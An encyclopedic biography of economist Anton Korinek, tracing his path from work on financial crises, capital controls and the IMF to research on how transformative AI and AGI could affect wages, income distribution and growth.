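# Anton Korinek: from the economics of financial crises to the economics of transformative AI

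## Who is Anton Korinek, and how did he become an economist?

Anton Korinek (born 1978) is an Austrian and American economist who studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could affect growth, wages and the distribution of income. As of December 2026, he is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave to lead research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He is also faculty co-director of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*).

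Korinek's subject was financial crises until 2015, before he turned to AI. But he could program, and knew what a neural network was, before he had taken a course in economics.

### From chemistry to economics

Korinek taught himself programming and studied neural networks as a teenager in Austria, according to *Anton Korinek* (Sablik 2025), an interview for the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He told Sablik in September 2025 that he had been a programmer for more than three decades, so he must have started at seventeen or younger. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections until its answers are right. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, though neural networks could do very little in the mid-1990s.

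In July 1996 he won a silver medal at the International Chemistry Olympiad in Moscow. The contest is for school students under twenty who do not attend specialized schools, and 175 of them from 45 countries competed that year, according to *International Chemistry Olympiad 1996* (1996), a report in the Swiss journal *Chimia*. (The Swiss report calls it the 27th Olympiad and Korinek's CV the 28th. The CV is right.)

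Korinek expected to become a natural scientist, but he chose economics at university. He told Sablik he chose it because it involves "more interactions with the real world than scientists generally have" while still using mathematical models to study its questions.

According to his curriculum vitae, *Anton Korinek* (2025), Korinek studied law and economics at the University of Vienna. He lists "Cand. iur." in 1997, which in Austria marks a student who has passed the first stage of the law course, but no law degree. In 2000 he took a master's in economics with distinction. Baron Alexandre Lamfalussy supervised his thesis, *Asymmetries in the European Monetary Transmission Mechanism*. Lamfalussy, a Hungarian-born Belgian central banker, had been the first president of the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank. The two presumably met at Louvain-la-Neuve in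 Belgium, where Lamfalussy taught and Korinek was an exchange student in 1999–2000.

The "transmission mechanism" of the title is the chain of effects through which a central bank's interest rate reaches firms and households. The same rate rise can affect countries differently, because it hurts families with variable-rate mortgages within months, while many families in countries where fixed rates are the norm do not notice for years. These differences were a pressing question in 2000 because eleven countries had just adopted a single currency, and with it a single interest rate. The question was also about how finance shapes the wider economy, and Korinek kept working on such questions for the next fifteen years.

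He also worked at Epicon Investment AG, an Austrian investment firm, which he joined as an intern in 1998 and where he headed the IT department from 1999 to 2001. The Museum of American Finance's *Anton Korinek* credits him with three years of work in the financial sector before his doctorate, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Anton Korinek* with several years in IT and finance. An older version of his CV, Korinek (2014), lists only the firm's name and the years 1998 to 2001. These accounts are consistent, but "three years of work experience" could suggest a break between degrees, and there was hardly one. He finished his master's in 2000 and spent the academic year before that in Belgium, so he must have combined the job with his studies for much of the time.

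In 2001 he was also a consultant to the Austrian central bank. The bank published his first paper, written with Eduard Hochreiter and Pierre Siklos, in 2002, when he was already in New York. It compared what different exchange-rate regimes might mean for three candidate regions. An exchange-rate regime is a country's choice between letting its currency float, tying it to another, or giving it up altogether.

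### Columbia and Joseph Stiglitz

Korinek began his doctorate at Columbia University in 2001 with a postgraduate fellowship from the Austrian education ministry. In an interview for Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight*, he recalled that first year as intense. The September 11 attacks came within weeks of the start of term. Joseph Stiglitz, who taught him first-year macroeconomics, won the Nobel Prize in economics that autumn with George Akerlof and Michael Spence for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other. For example, used-car buyers can't tell which cars have hidden faults, so they offer less for every car, and owners of good cars keep them off the market.

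Stiglitz became his dissertation adviser. Korinek also worked as his research assistant and, from 2002 to 2007, as a consultant to the Initiative for Policy Dialogue, a Columbia think tank that Stiglitz had founded. Korinek's page on RePEc, an online index of economics papers, lists their joint work from 2008, on how firms respond to changes in dividend taxes, to 2026, when they issued a new version of a paper on steering technological progress. Korinek told the department that Stiglitz had "the most formative influence on my development as an economist." Their eighteen years of joint papers, on subjects as far apart as dividends and AI, are better evidence of that influence than the compliment, since former students often say such things about famous advisers.

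Stiglitz typically starts from a specific market failure and then asks what a government could do about it. Korinek carried this approach into his papers on crises and many of his papers on AI.

While at Columbia, Korinek also worked with economists other than Stiglitz. He was a visiting scholar at the World Bank in 2004, and he wrote two papers with Johan Mistiaen and Martin Ravallion on people who do not answer surveys. If rich households refuse interviews more often than poor ones, a survey will understate inequality, and statisticians have to infer the missing answers. Korinek was publishing on income distribution more than a decade before he wrote about AI and inequality.

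He received his PhD with distinction in 2007. His dissertation, *Dollar Borrowing in Emerging Markets*, dealt with the dangers developing economies face when they borrow in a currency they cannot print. Stiglitz was his main supervisor. The other committee members were Patrick Bolton (corporate finance), Robert Hodrick (international finance), and the international economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein. In the Columbia interview, Korinek said he had learned a great deal from Davis, Bolton and Weinstein as well. More generally, he valued the freedom he had at Columbia to pursue questions he thought important.

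### Academic posts and research networks

Korinek has held faculty posts at three American universities. The 2025 CV and two earlier versions, Korinek (2021) and Korinek (2024), give the same dates for these posts.

| Years | Rank | University |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Assistant professor of economics | University of Maryland |
| 2013–2018 | Assistant professor of economics | Johns Hopkins University |
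| 2018–2021 | Associate professor, Department of Economics and Darden School of Business | University of Virginia |
| 2021– | Professor, same department and school (on leave from 2026) | University of Virginia |

Korinek arrived at Maryland in 2007, as the American mortgage market was failing, and stayed a year longer than he did at Johns Hopkins. In 2008–09 he organized a reading group on the crisis. EABCN's *Anton Korinek*, a profile from those years on the website of a European network of business-cycle researchers, describes his subject as "the macroeconomics of imperfect capital markets." A capital market is imperfect when, for example, a sound business cannot get a loan because it has no building to pledge as security.

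Korinek has taught MBA students about AI and the future of work at the Darden School, the University of Virginia's graduate business school, but his main base is the economics department. His RePEc profile, which gives each affiliation a percentage, lists the department at 97 percent and Darden at 1 percent.

Some institutional web pages about him are out of date. The Stanford lab's page still has "Associate Professor" above text that calls him a professor. The Darden School of Business' *Anton Korinek* mentions his seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council but not his job at the company. The best source for his leave is Anthropic's announcement, which describes him as joining "on leave from his role as Professor of Economics." SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the hire on March 11, so Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, is probably wrong to count him among professors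 whom Google and Anthropic have hired "since May."

The remaining 2 percent of his RePEc affiliation belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), neither of which is an employer in the usual sense. The NBER is a private American non-profit, founded in 1920, that conducts economic research and shares it with academics, officials and business. Its affiliates are mostly professors who keep their university jobs, meet at its conferences and issue early versions of their papers in its working-paper series, which economists read long before the papers appear in journals. Korinek was a faculty research fellow, the junior grade, from 2012 to 2018, and has been a research associate since. The NBER also published *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which he edited with Agrawal and Brynjolfsson. The CEPR is a similar organization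 based in Europe. He has been a research fellow there since 2019 and has led its research and policy network on AI since 2024.

NBER and CEPR working papers are circulated drafts. Both organizations are selective about who can publish in their series, but inclusion does not mean that referees have approved a paper.

### What an applied theorist does

"By methodology, I'm an applied theorist," Korinek told Sablik. Applied theorists build small mathematical models of particular real-world problems. A pure theorist might ask what is true of all markets, and an empirical economist might collect data on one of them. An applied theorist writes down who is making a decision, what they know and what limits they face, works out what everyone does once they all react to one another, and then asks whether a regulator facing the same limits could do better.

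Rush-hour traffic is an example. Suppose a trip across town is worth $5 to a driver and costs her $4 in gas and time, so she goes. Her car also slows everybody behind her, and those delays add up to $3, so a trip worth $5 has cost $7 in all. The $3 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on others and that the decision-maker does not take into account. A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm. With a $3 charge for driving at that hour, she stays home, while a driver whose trip is worth $9 pays the charge and goes, as he should.

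In symbols, a driver goes if *v* > *c*, where *v* is the value of the trip and *c* is her own cost. The trip is worthwhile for the city as a whole only if *v* > *c* + *e*, where *e* is the cost to other people. A tax *t* raises her cost to *c* + *t*, so setting *t* = *e* makes the two conditions the same. No official needs to know how much any driver values a trip, but someone does need to know *e*, which can't be derived from the model. Applied theory can usually show that a tax would help and what the right tax depends on, but the number has to come from data, and the argument depends on assumptions about how people behave.

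The label fits most of Korinek's work, though not the survey papers, which were statistical. He told Sablik that AI models have saved him a lot of time on derivations and proofs since about the fall of 2024.

For the first part of his career, he applied the method to *macro-finance*, the study of how borrowing, asset prices and financial markets affect the whole economy. For example, when house prices fall, a bank may refuse to renew a loan that a café owner took out against her home. She may then lay off waiters even though her customers want as much coffee as before.

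His later work relies heavily on the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owner of the shop and ovens, its labor share is 60 percent. For the United States, Korinek told Sablik that roughly two-thirds of all income comes from labor, while *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from 60 percent. Estimates vary partly because statisticians have different ways of dividing self-employed people's earnings between labor and capital. A self-employed plumber's earnings, for example, are both wages and a return on the van and tools.

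*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as people do. It could prepare a family's tax return, plan a school's timetable and then learn an unfamiliar office job from the manual, as a new hire would. Definitions vary, and the differences matter for economics. Korinek pointed out to Sablik that OpenAI's version, a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," also covers physical work, so it requires good robots as well as good software.

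Korinek distinguishes AGI from *transformative AI*, of which AGI would be one form. AI would count as transformative if it changed daily life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which moved most families off the land and into towns and wage work. It would not have to be general. A few hundred narrow systems, such as one that drives trucks and another that settles insurance claims, might together cause that much change.

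## What did he find out about financial crises, and how did he work with the IMF?

In his dissertation, Korinek studied why companies in emerging economies borrow so much in dollars when their customers pay them in local money. If a Thai company borrows $1 million when a dollar costs 25 baht, it owes 25 million baht. If the dollar then rises to 50 baht, as it briefly did in January 1998, the company owes 50 million. It has probably lost sales as well, because currencies tend to fall when economies do badly. With a loan in baht, it would still owe 25 million, and the foreign lender would bear the currency loss.

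Foreign lenders charge extra interest on baht loans to cover that risk. A sensible company may well decide that the insurance isn't worth the premium. In *Excessive Dollar Borrowing in Emerging Markets* (Korinek 2007), he asked why borrowing in dollars should be wrong for the country as a whole if borrowers understand the risk.

Economists had already offered several explanations for why companies in poorer countries borrowed in dollars, and Korinek found all of them incomplete. Barry Eichengreen and Ricardo Hausmann held that there was no market for these countries' debt in their own currencies, but by 2007 an active one had developed. Paul Krugman suggested that companies took the risk because they expected a government rescue, yet companies that no government was likely to rescue also owed a lot of dollars. Ricardo Caballero and Arvind Krishnamurthy blamed weak domestic financial markets.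 Korinek argued that their result required a strong assumption, either that companies could not tell in advance whether they would be short of cash in a crisis, or that the outcome should be compared with what a government could achieve if it could compensate losers at will.

His own answer was that companies ignore how their debts affect the exchange rate. In a bad year, companies that owe dollars have less left to spend at home. Weaker spending pushes the currency down further, which makes everyone's dollar debts harder to repay and lowers the dollar value of the property they can offer as security. No company is large enough to move the baht, so each treats the risk of a crash as something it cannot change. Urging companies to be prudent would not help much either, because if all the others borrowed in baht, the currency would be steadier and the last company could save on interest by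 borrowing in dollars.

This is a *pecuniary externality*, an externality that works through prices. Most are harmless. A family that outbids others for a house pushes up prices on the street, but the sellers gain what later buyers lose. A pecuniary externality becomes harmful when the price also determines how much people can borrow, because a fall in the price then cuts off credit just when borrowers need it.

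### How a fall in prices feeds on itself

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Each of many identical firms holds a building worth 100. Lenders let a firm owe up to 60 percent of its building's value, and each firm owes 58. Then bad news lowers the price to 90. The limit falls to 54, so each firm must repay 4 at once, which it does by cutting its spending. The lower spending across the economy reduces the price of buildings further, to 85. The limit is now 51, and each firm has to repay 3 more.

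If every later round is three-quarters the size of the one before, as the second is here, the process continues like this:

| Stage | Price of building | Debt limit | Debt before repayment | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 100 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| First round | 90 | 54 | 58 | 4 |
| Second round | 85 | 51 | 54 | 3 |
| Third round | 81.25 | 48.75 | 51 | 2.25 |
| End | 70 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

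The bad news took 10 off the price, and the forced repayments took off another 20. Each firm has repaid 16 in all.

Now suppose one firm had been more careful and owed 57. The price would still have fallen to 70, because one firm makes no visible difference, and the careful firm would have had to repay 15, which is 1 less than before. But if all the firms had owed 57, the first repayment would have been 3, the price would have settled at 75, and each firm would have repaid only 12, which is 4 less. Each unit of debt therefore causes 4 units of forced repayment, but the borrower, like the rush-hour driver, counts only its own share of 1 and leaves out the 3 that fall on other firms.

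### The tax on borrowing

A Pigouvian tax makes the borrower count the rest. Korinek developed the idea with Olivier Jeanne, an economist at Johns Hopkins, in a short 2010 article on capital flows and then in a longer paper on credit booms in general. In the published version of the longer paper, *Managing credit booms and busts* (Jeanne and Korinek 2019), the right tax is the product of three quantities. In simplified notation, leaving out interest and the discounting of future costs, it is

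τ = E[ λ × φ × p′(W) ]

where

- τ is the tax on each dollar borrowed;
- E is the average over everything that might happen next year, with likelier outcomes counting for more;
- λ is what it would be worth to a borrower to owe one more dollar than the limit allows, which is zero in good times, when nobody is at the limit;
- φ is the share of the asset's value that a borrower may owe;
- W is borrowers' net worth, meaning what they have left after subtracting their debts, and p′(W) is how much the asset's price rises if every borrower has one dollar more of it.

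In the illustration, φ is 0.6. Owing one dollar less left the price at 75 instead of 70, so p′(W) is 5. Multiplying the two gives the 3 that the borrower ignores. Suppose that having to repay a dollar early costs a firm 10 cents, perhaps because it abandons a half-finished workshop, and that such a crisis comes once in twenty years. Then the tax is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.6 × 5, or 1.5 cents per dollar borrowed.

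Jeanne and Korinek's own figure was lower. In a 2010 draft that calibrated the model to American small businesses and households, the tax rose to about half a percentage point of outstanding debt in booms. It can fall to zero in a bust, since borrowers already at their limit cannot borrow more anyway. Regulators can find φ in loan contracts, but λ and the chance of a crisis are much harder to know, and the tax is proportional to both.

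Such a tax could be a *capital control*, a tax or limit on money crossing a country's borders. It could also be *macroprudential regulation*, rules on borrowing and lending that protect the whole financial system rather than a single bank. In 2007 Korinek favored a capital control on dollar debt. Foreign lenders would have to deposit part of each dollar loan in local currency and earn no interest on the deposit, much as Chile had required in the 1990s.

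He wanted the charge to rise with the extra interest on local-currency loans, because a fixed charge could leave a country stuck with too much dollar debt. Heavy dollar debt makes the currency unstable, so lenders demand even more interest on local-currency loans, and borrowing in dollars looks cheap despite the charge.

### Which debts do the most harm

In Korinek's 2010 model with Jeanne, foreign-currency debt was the only kind of foreign finance, so the only possible remedy was to reduce it. He later allowed for several kinds in *Regulating Capital Flows to Emerging Markets* (Korinek 2017), published in a journal in 2018, and reached a different view of what regulators should do.

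Using data from past crises, he estimated that each dollar of debt owed in dollars did up to 45 cents of harm that the borrower had not taken into account. Debt in local currency did about half as much, and foreign purchases of shares did less still. Foreign direct investment, as when a German carmaker builds a factory in Thailand, did the least. If Thailand has a crisis, the carmaker earns less from the factory, but nobody has to find dollars to repay a loan. Crises are rare, so the taxes are much lower than 45 percent, at up to 3 percent for dollar debt and close to zero for direct investment.

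He concluded that governments should mainly try to change the mix of foreign money rather than the total. In a simulation fitted to the Thai crisis of 1997–98, the right taxes led the country to build up extra insurance worth 5 percent of its annual output, which cut the fall in domestic spending during a crisis by more than half. In the same simulation, taxing every kind of inflow at one rate brought hardly any benefit.

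Other economists were building similar models. In *Overborrowing and Systemic Externalities in the Business Cycle*, Javier Bianchi, whose Maryland dissertation Korinek lists among those he advised, found that the externality made financial crises seven times as likely. Such figures come from simulations, and economists can't observe Thailand over the same period both with and without the tax, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

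### Two further results

When indebted households have to cut their spending, a central bank normally lowers interest rates so that savers will spend more. In *Liquidity Trap and Excessive Leverage*, Korinek and Simsek (2016) studied what happens when rates are near zero and cannot fall further. Total spending drops, incomes drop with it, and the earlier borrowing ends up harming even people who owed nothing. They recommended debt limits and compulsory insurance for borrowers, and found that raising interest rates during the boom could even increase debt, because households borrow more to get through the slump that higher rates cause. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare show that MIT was still teaching the paper in spring 2026.

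Dávila and Korinek (2018), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, worked out when effects of this kind justify intervention. People generally borrow too much if the borrowing limit depends on the price of the collateral, as in the illustration. But if a price change only shifts money between buyers and sellers, they may borrow too much or too little. Dávila and Korinek therefore warned policymakers that a fire sale, in which firms short of cash sell assets cheaply, is not in itself a reason to regulate.

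The warning applies to the tax formula too. Many lenders look at a company's earnings rather than the value of its buildings, so a fall in building prices does not shrink those companies' credit limits. A tax designed around building prices could be badly wrong for them.

### Why not clean up afterwards?

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, thought that central banks should leave booms alone and deal with the damage afterwards. There is a good case for this, because officials cannot easily tell a dangerous boom from a healthy one, and a tax on borrowing discourages useful loans as well as reckless ones. If a central bank can stop the spiral after the first round by lending to firms that are short of cash, there may be no need to burden everyone in advance.

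Jeanne and Korinek replied to this argument in *Macroprudential Regulation Versus Mopping Up After the Crash* (2020). In a 2013 draft, they found that governments should generally use both prevention and rescue, and they rejected Greenspan's doctrine outright. Their main point was that a government may promise beforehand not to help, but will want to once the crash comes. Borrowers know this and take on more debt. A tax during the boom offsets the temptation to borrow more. They also opposed saving the tax revenue in a bailout fund.

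Jeanne and Korinek were more guarded in the abstract of the published article. They accepted that prior regulation has no role if rescue costs nothing and goes to everyone alike, or if a central bank's promise to lend is so credible that the panic never starts. Few real rescues meet those conditions. Help usually goes to the institutions in trouble, which rewards the ones that borrowed most. But Greenspan's side can point out that lenders find ways around rules. Jeanne and Korinek conceded much of this in the 2013 draft, where they recommended relying on rescue alone, and committing in advance to a smaller one, when circumvention makes regulation work badly.

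### Do capital controls work in practice?

A model can show that a tax on foreign borrowing would help if people paid it, but banks and companies may avoid the tax by relabeling their loans or routing them through another country. Korinek reviewed the evidence on such controls with Bilge Erten and José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia, in *Capital Controls* (Erten, Korinek and Ocampo 2021). They judged controls by whether they make the financial system less fragile and the economy more stable, and discussed at length why this is hard to measure.

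One difficulty is that researchers have several ways of scoring how open a country is to foreign money, each with its own weaknesses. Another is *endogeneity*, which here means that the policy responds to the problem it should solve. Governments tend to tighten controls when money is pouring in, so the countries with controls may also be the ones with the wildest booms. A simple comparison may then make controls look useless or even harmful. On theoretical grounds, Erten and colleagues favored controls that governments tighten in booms and loosen in busts.

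In his paper on the different kinds of capital flows, Korinek cited a survey by Nicolas Magud and colleagues. It found robust evidence that capital controls change the kinds of debt a country takes on, but their effect on the total was doubtful. This finding suits his argument, since he wants to change the mix.

In another survey, *Capital Controls*, Rebucci and Ma concluded that controls can have the intended effects but that the research is partly inconclusive. They added that macroprudential rules can correct the same problem, so a government convinced by the externality argument need not choose capital controls. Their survey is not fully independent of Korinek, who co-chaired Chang Ma's dissertation committee. The evidence supports a modest case for controls on risky debt but does not establish whether a typical country gains from them overall.

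### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and advises nearly every government, so its opinion of capital controls matters to finance ministers. Korinek has worked with it on and off since 2011. The dates in this table for his posts and papers come from his 2025 CV.

| Years | Korinek's work | IMF policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Visiting scholar in the research department; two articles in the *IMF Economic Review* | |
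| 2012 | Staff discussion note with Jonathan Ostry and Atish Ghosh | Accepts capital controls in some circumstances |
| 2013–14 | Resident scholar, then visiting scholar again | |
| 2019–20 | Consultant to the Independent Evaluation Office; background paper | |
| 2022 | Brookings comment with Prakash Loungani and Ostry | Widens the circumstances |
| 2024–25 | Consultant to the evaluation office again, and to the IMF's training institute | |

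The IMF had long discouraged capital controls. In late 2012 it adopted an "institutional view" that accepted them in some cases, mainly when a surge of foreign money threatened to overwhelm a country's other policies. In March 2022 it also accepted that a country with a dangerous build-up of foreign-currency debt might restrict inflows before any surge. Korinek had recommended something close to this in 2007.

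Korinek's 2011 article on capital flows came out a year before the IMF's new policy, but that doesn't show that it caused the change. *IMF's Unfinished Business*, a commentary on Columbia University's website, goes directly from the article to the policy. However, Ostry and other IMF staff had published on the use of capital controls in 2010, before Korinek held any post there, and several emerging economies had started managing inflows without waiting for permission.

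Other economists also contributed to the theory. Slides from a 2011 IMF seminar compare foreign capital to a shared pool of water that people should pay to use when it is plentiful, so that some is left for a drought. The slides cite Korinek and Bianchi for one version of the argument, and Caballero and Guido Lorenzoni for another.

The seminar is evidence that people at the IMF were discussing his work the year before the policy changed. He then wrote a 2012 staff discussion note, *Multilateral Aspects of Managing the Capital Account*, with two of the staff members most involved in the subject. It addressed the international side of the question, since money that one country turns away may flood into its neighbors. Such notes give their authors' views and are not IMF policy. It is fair to say that he helped supply the reasoning for a change that IMF staff had already begun to argue for,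 but the record does not show that the IMF would have decided differently without him.

Korinek later assessed the IMF's work in a 2020 background paper for its Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's performance and operates separately from its management. He wrote it for the office's evaluation of the IMF's advice on capital flows. In *Resources on Capital Controls*, he describes the paper as an assessment of how far the IMF's policy frameworks fit the theoretical research. He was well qualified to make that assessment, but he had also helped develop the theory he was judging the IMF against.

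The IMF's 2022 revision did not satisfy Korinek. He, Loungani and Ostry titled their Brookings comment "Welcome fixes but major rethinking is still needed." Korinek and Ostry, the senior IMF author on the 2012 note, were two of its three authors, and ten years later both thought the IMF had not gone far enough.

Korinek's most recent study of the IMF, a working paper called *Reading the Fund*, uses large language models to analyze the IMF's advice on taxes and public spending. He wrote it with Jay Amgalan and Jeremie Cohen-Setton. The IMF writes regular reports on nearly all of its members, which add up to far more pages than three economists could read and classify by hand. His CV lists the paper under the economics of AI rather than international finance.

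## Why did he turn to AI, and what has he argued since?

Korinek traces his interest in AI to the early 2010s, when deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to improve faster than people in the 1990s had expected. He told Sablik that if the brain is a very complicated neural network, it is natural to wonder whether and how soon artificial ones will do everything else a brain does. The question became more personal when his first child was born in 2015. At the time, he thought AI would become very powerful within a couple of decades, perhaps in his own lifetime and almost certainly in his daughter's.

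He decided that year to change field. "I am shifting my research towards AI," he told his future colleagues at Virginia before he joined them in 2018. According to Cole, they were supportive.

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he saw his first demonstration of a modern chatbot and was "quite blown away." He concluded that powerful general-purpose systems would arrive much sooner than he had thought, and asked himself how to spend the time left before machines could do better research than he could. He chose to work on the economic questions that AI raises, above all how to share its gains broadly, and to stay at the cutting edge of using it. The second aim led to *Generative AI for Economic Research*, his guide to language models for economists. The *Journal of Economic Literature* published it in December 2023, and he has updated it several times.

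### How gradual the change was

The record supports this account, though Korinek's first paper on AI came about two years after the decision, a normal gap in economics. His CV lists no paper, course or conference on AI for 2015 or 2016. He attended an NBER meeting on the economics of AI in 2017, and that December he and Stiglitz issued a working paper on AI and income distribution. In 2018 he taught an undergraduate course on AI and automation and organized a conference on the macroeconomics of AI with the IMF and the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a foundation that funds economic research. He organized another in 2020.

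Korinek's move to AI took at least five years, so Sablik overstates it in writing that he has turned "exclusively" to AI over the last decade. Korinek published articles on financial crises with Jeanne in 2019 and 2020, the survey of capital controls in 2021, and an article on the IMF's policies in 2022. Journals publish slowly, and a draft of the 2019 article had existed since 2010, so he was working on crises less than these dates suggest. But his assessment for the IMF's evaluation office was new work in 2019–20, and he co-chaired an INET working group on macroeconomic externalities until 2023.

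### A harm that works through wages

He took his old tools with him. Suppose ten bookkeepers in a town earn $50,000 each, and then software arrives that does the same job for $30,000 a year. To keep their jobs, the bookkeepers have to accept $30,000. Together they lose $200,000, and their employers gain exactly that much. Five small shops, for which bookkeeping is worth $40,000 a year, can now afford it too, and each comes out $10,000 ahead. The town as a whole is $50,000 richer, and every bookkeeper is poorer. (The numbers are invented.)

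Korinek and Stiglitz called this kind of loss a pecuniary externality in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017, published as a book chapter in 2019), and cited Korinek's paper with Dávila for the theory. Falling wages do harm in this paper because workers have no insurance against them, whereas falling prices did harm in the crisis papers because they cut off credit.

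Korinek and Stiglitz imagined people buying insurance before they knew whether they would become workers or inventors. Everyone would want it, and when new machines came, the inventors would have to pay the workers. No such market exists, partly because nobody can write a policy on a machine that hasn't been thought of yet. By the time people can describe the machine, the danger is real and the premium is high. Inventors, who would have to sell the insurance, also know more about what is coming than the workers who would buy it. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore saw government compensation as a substitute for the missing market, which makes it a matter of efficiency as well as fairness.

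A skeptic can reply that nobody signed such a contract. Korinek and Stiglitz conceded that inventors who had to hand over all their gains would have little reason to invent, so even an ideal market might not insure workers fully. Their argument supports some compensation but does not determine how much.

They were more specific about where the money could come from. If machines can replace workers and firms can build as many machines as they like, the gains eventually go to the owners of things in fixed supply, such as land. A government can tax land without reducing its supply. It could also shorten patents, so that inventions become cheap sooner, or tax capital and pay the proceeds to workers, as long as investors do not cut back much in response. If compensation costs too much, the people who lose out have good reason to oppose the technology.

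### Steering innovation

Another remedy is to influence which technologies people invent. In *Steering Technological Progress*, his slides for the 2020 conference with the IMF, Korinek (2020) gave two examples of technology that makes labor more useful: Google Maps and augmented-reality devices that teach workers new skills. Governments could encourage such inventions by choosing which research to sponsor, using taxes and subsidies, or giving unions and works councils a say.

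It is not always clear which inventions qualify. Google Maps lets a newcomer drive a taxi, but it also makes a veteran's knowledge of the streets worth less. In a later paper also titled *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) proposed judging an invention by whether it complements labor, how well paid the affected workers are, and labor's share of the cost of the goods involved.

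They also found that steering is most valuable where the social safety net works badly. As technology reduces the value of labor, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but beyond a certain point little of that value is left to protect, and governments do better to redistribute income directly. Inventors should then aim to improve people's lives rather than their productivity at work.

### What happens to wages on the way to AGI

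Korinek was already thinking about that later stage in February 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) contrasted people who saw AI as one more wave of automation with people who expected AGI to make human labor redundant. They added in their slides that "we are clearly not there yet."

Six years later he modeled the transition with Donghyun Suh, whose dissertation committee at Virginia he chaired. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity is how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more computing than adding up a column of numbers. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that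 level rises as computing improves.

In the model, tasks do not substitute well for one another. A restaurant that cooks twice as much food still needs someone to serve it. If machines can cook but not serve, more machines in the kitchen make waiters more valuable. Once machines can serve too, waiters compete with them and earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Labor stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as

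K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital (machines), L is the amount of labor, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 units of capital for each unit of labor. At 90 percent it needs more than 9, and at 99 percent more than 99. At 100 percent no amount is enough, and wages collapse however much people save.

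The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. There may be, because the brain's computing power is finite. If there isn't, some tasks will always remain for people, and with enough of them wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Tasks that only people can do shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
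| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth reaches 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks goes quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Not stated | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 as investment catches up |

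With the values they chose, the wage after a collapse is a little over a third of the starting wage. The same values imply that automation can speed up a good deal before it hurts workers in the long run, provided some tasks always remain for humans. Faster automation raises wage growth until the stock of human-only tasks is shrinking by 9 percent a year. Beyond that rate wage growth slows, and above 18 percent it stops.

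Korinek and Suh took the dates in the two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Their model assumes these dates and shows what would follow, so its results are not evidence that Hinton is right.

Many labor economists would object that technology has always created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh replied that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result is wanted, writes a draft, and reads and judges the output, all tasks that people did long before the job existed. If they are right, a machine that can do those tasks can also do the new jobs. Their model is too pessimistic if new work requires abilities that no existing job uses.

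It may also be too optimistic. When Korinek and Suh added a resource that nobody can produce, such as minerals, and gave it a tenth of the economy's income, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stopped being scarce after 25. But society could reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing.

### Could growth explode?

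Korinek and Suh mostly took the speed of automation as given. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, January 2026), Korinek and his three co-authors looked at what happens when AI speeds up its own development.

Self-improvement does not have to end in an explosion, because progress slows down if each advance makes the next one harder to find. But two feedback loops speed progress up. First, better chips help researchers write better software, which helps them design better chips. Google has reportedly used an AI method to lay out parts of its own AI chips since 2020. Second, a richer economy can buy more chips to run more AI researchers, whose work makes the economy richer still. Rising income does not increase the number of human researchers in the same way, since people do not have more children when their country gets richer.

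In the simplest version of the model, growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S / β_S + f_H / β_H + f_A / (α × β_A) > 1

where

- f is the share of tasks that AI automates in the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A);
- β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which the authors put at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole;
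- α is the labor share.

With a labor share of 60 percent, automating a given share of chip research counts five times as much as automating the same share of software research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives 13 percent as the share at which growth becomes explosive if AI automates an equal share of everything.

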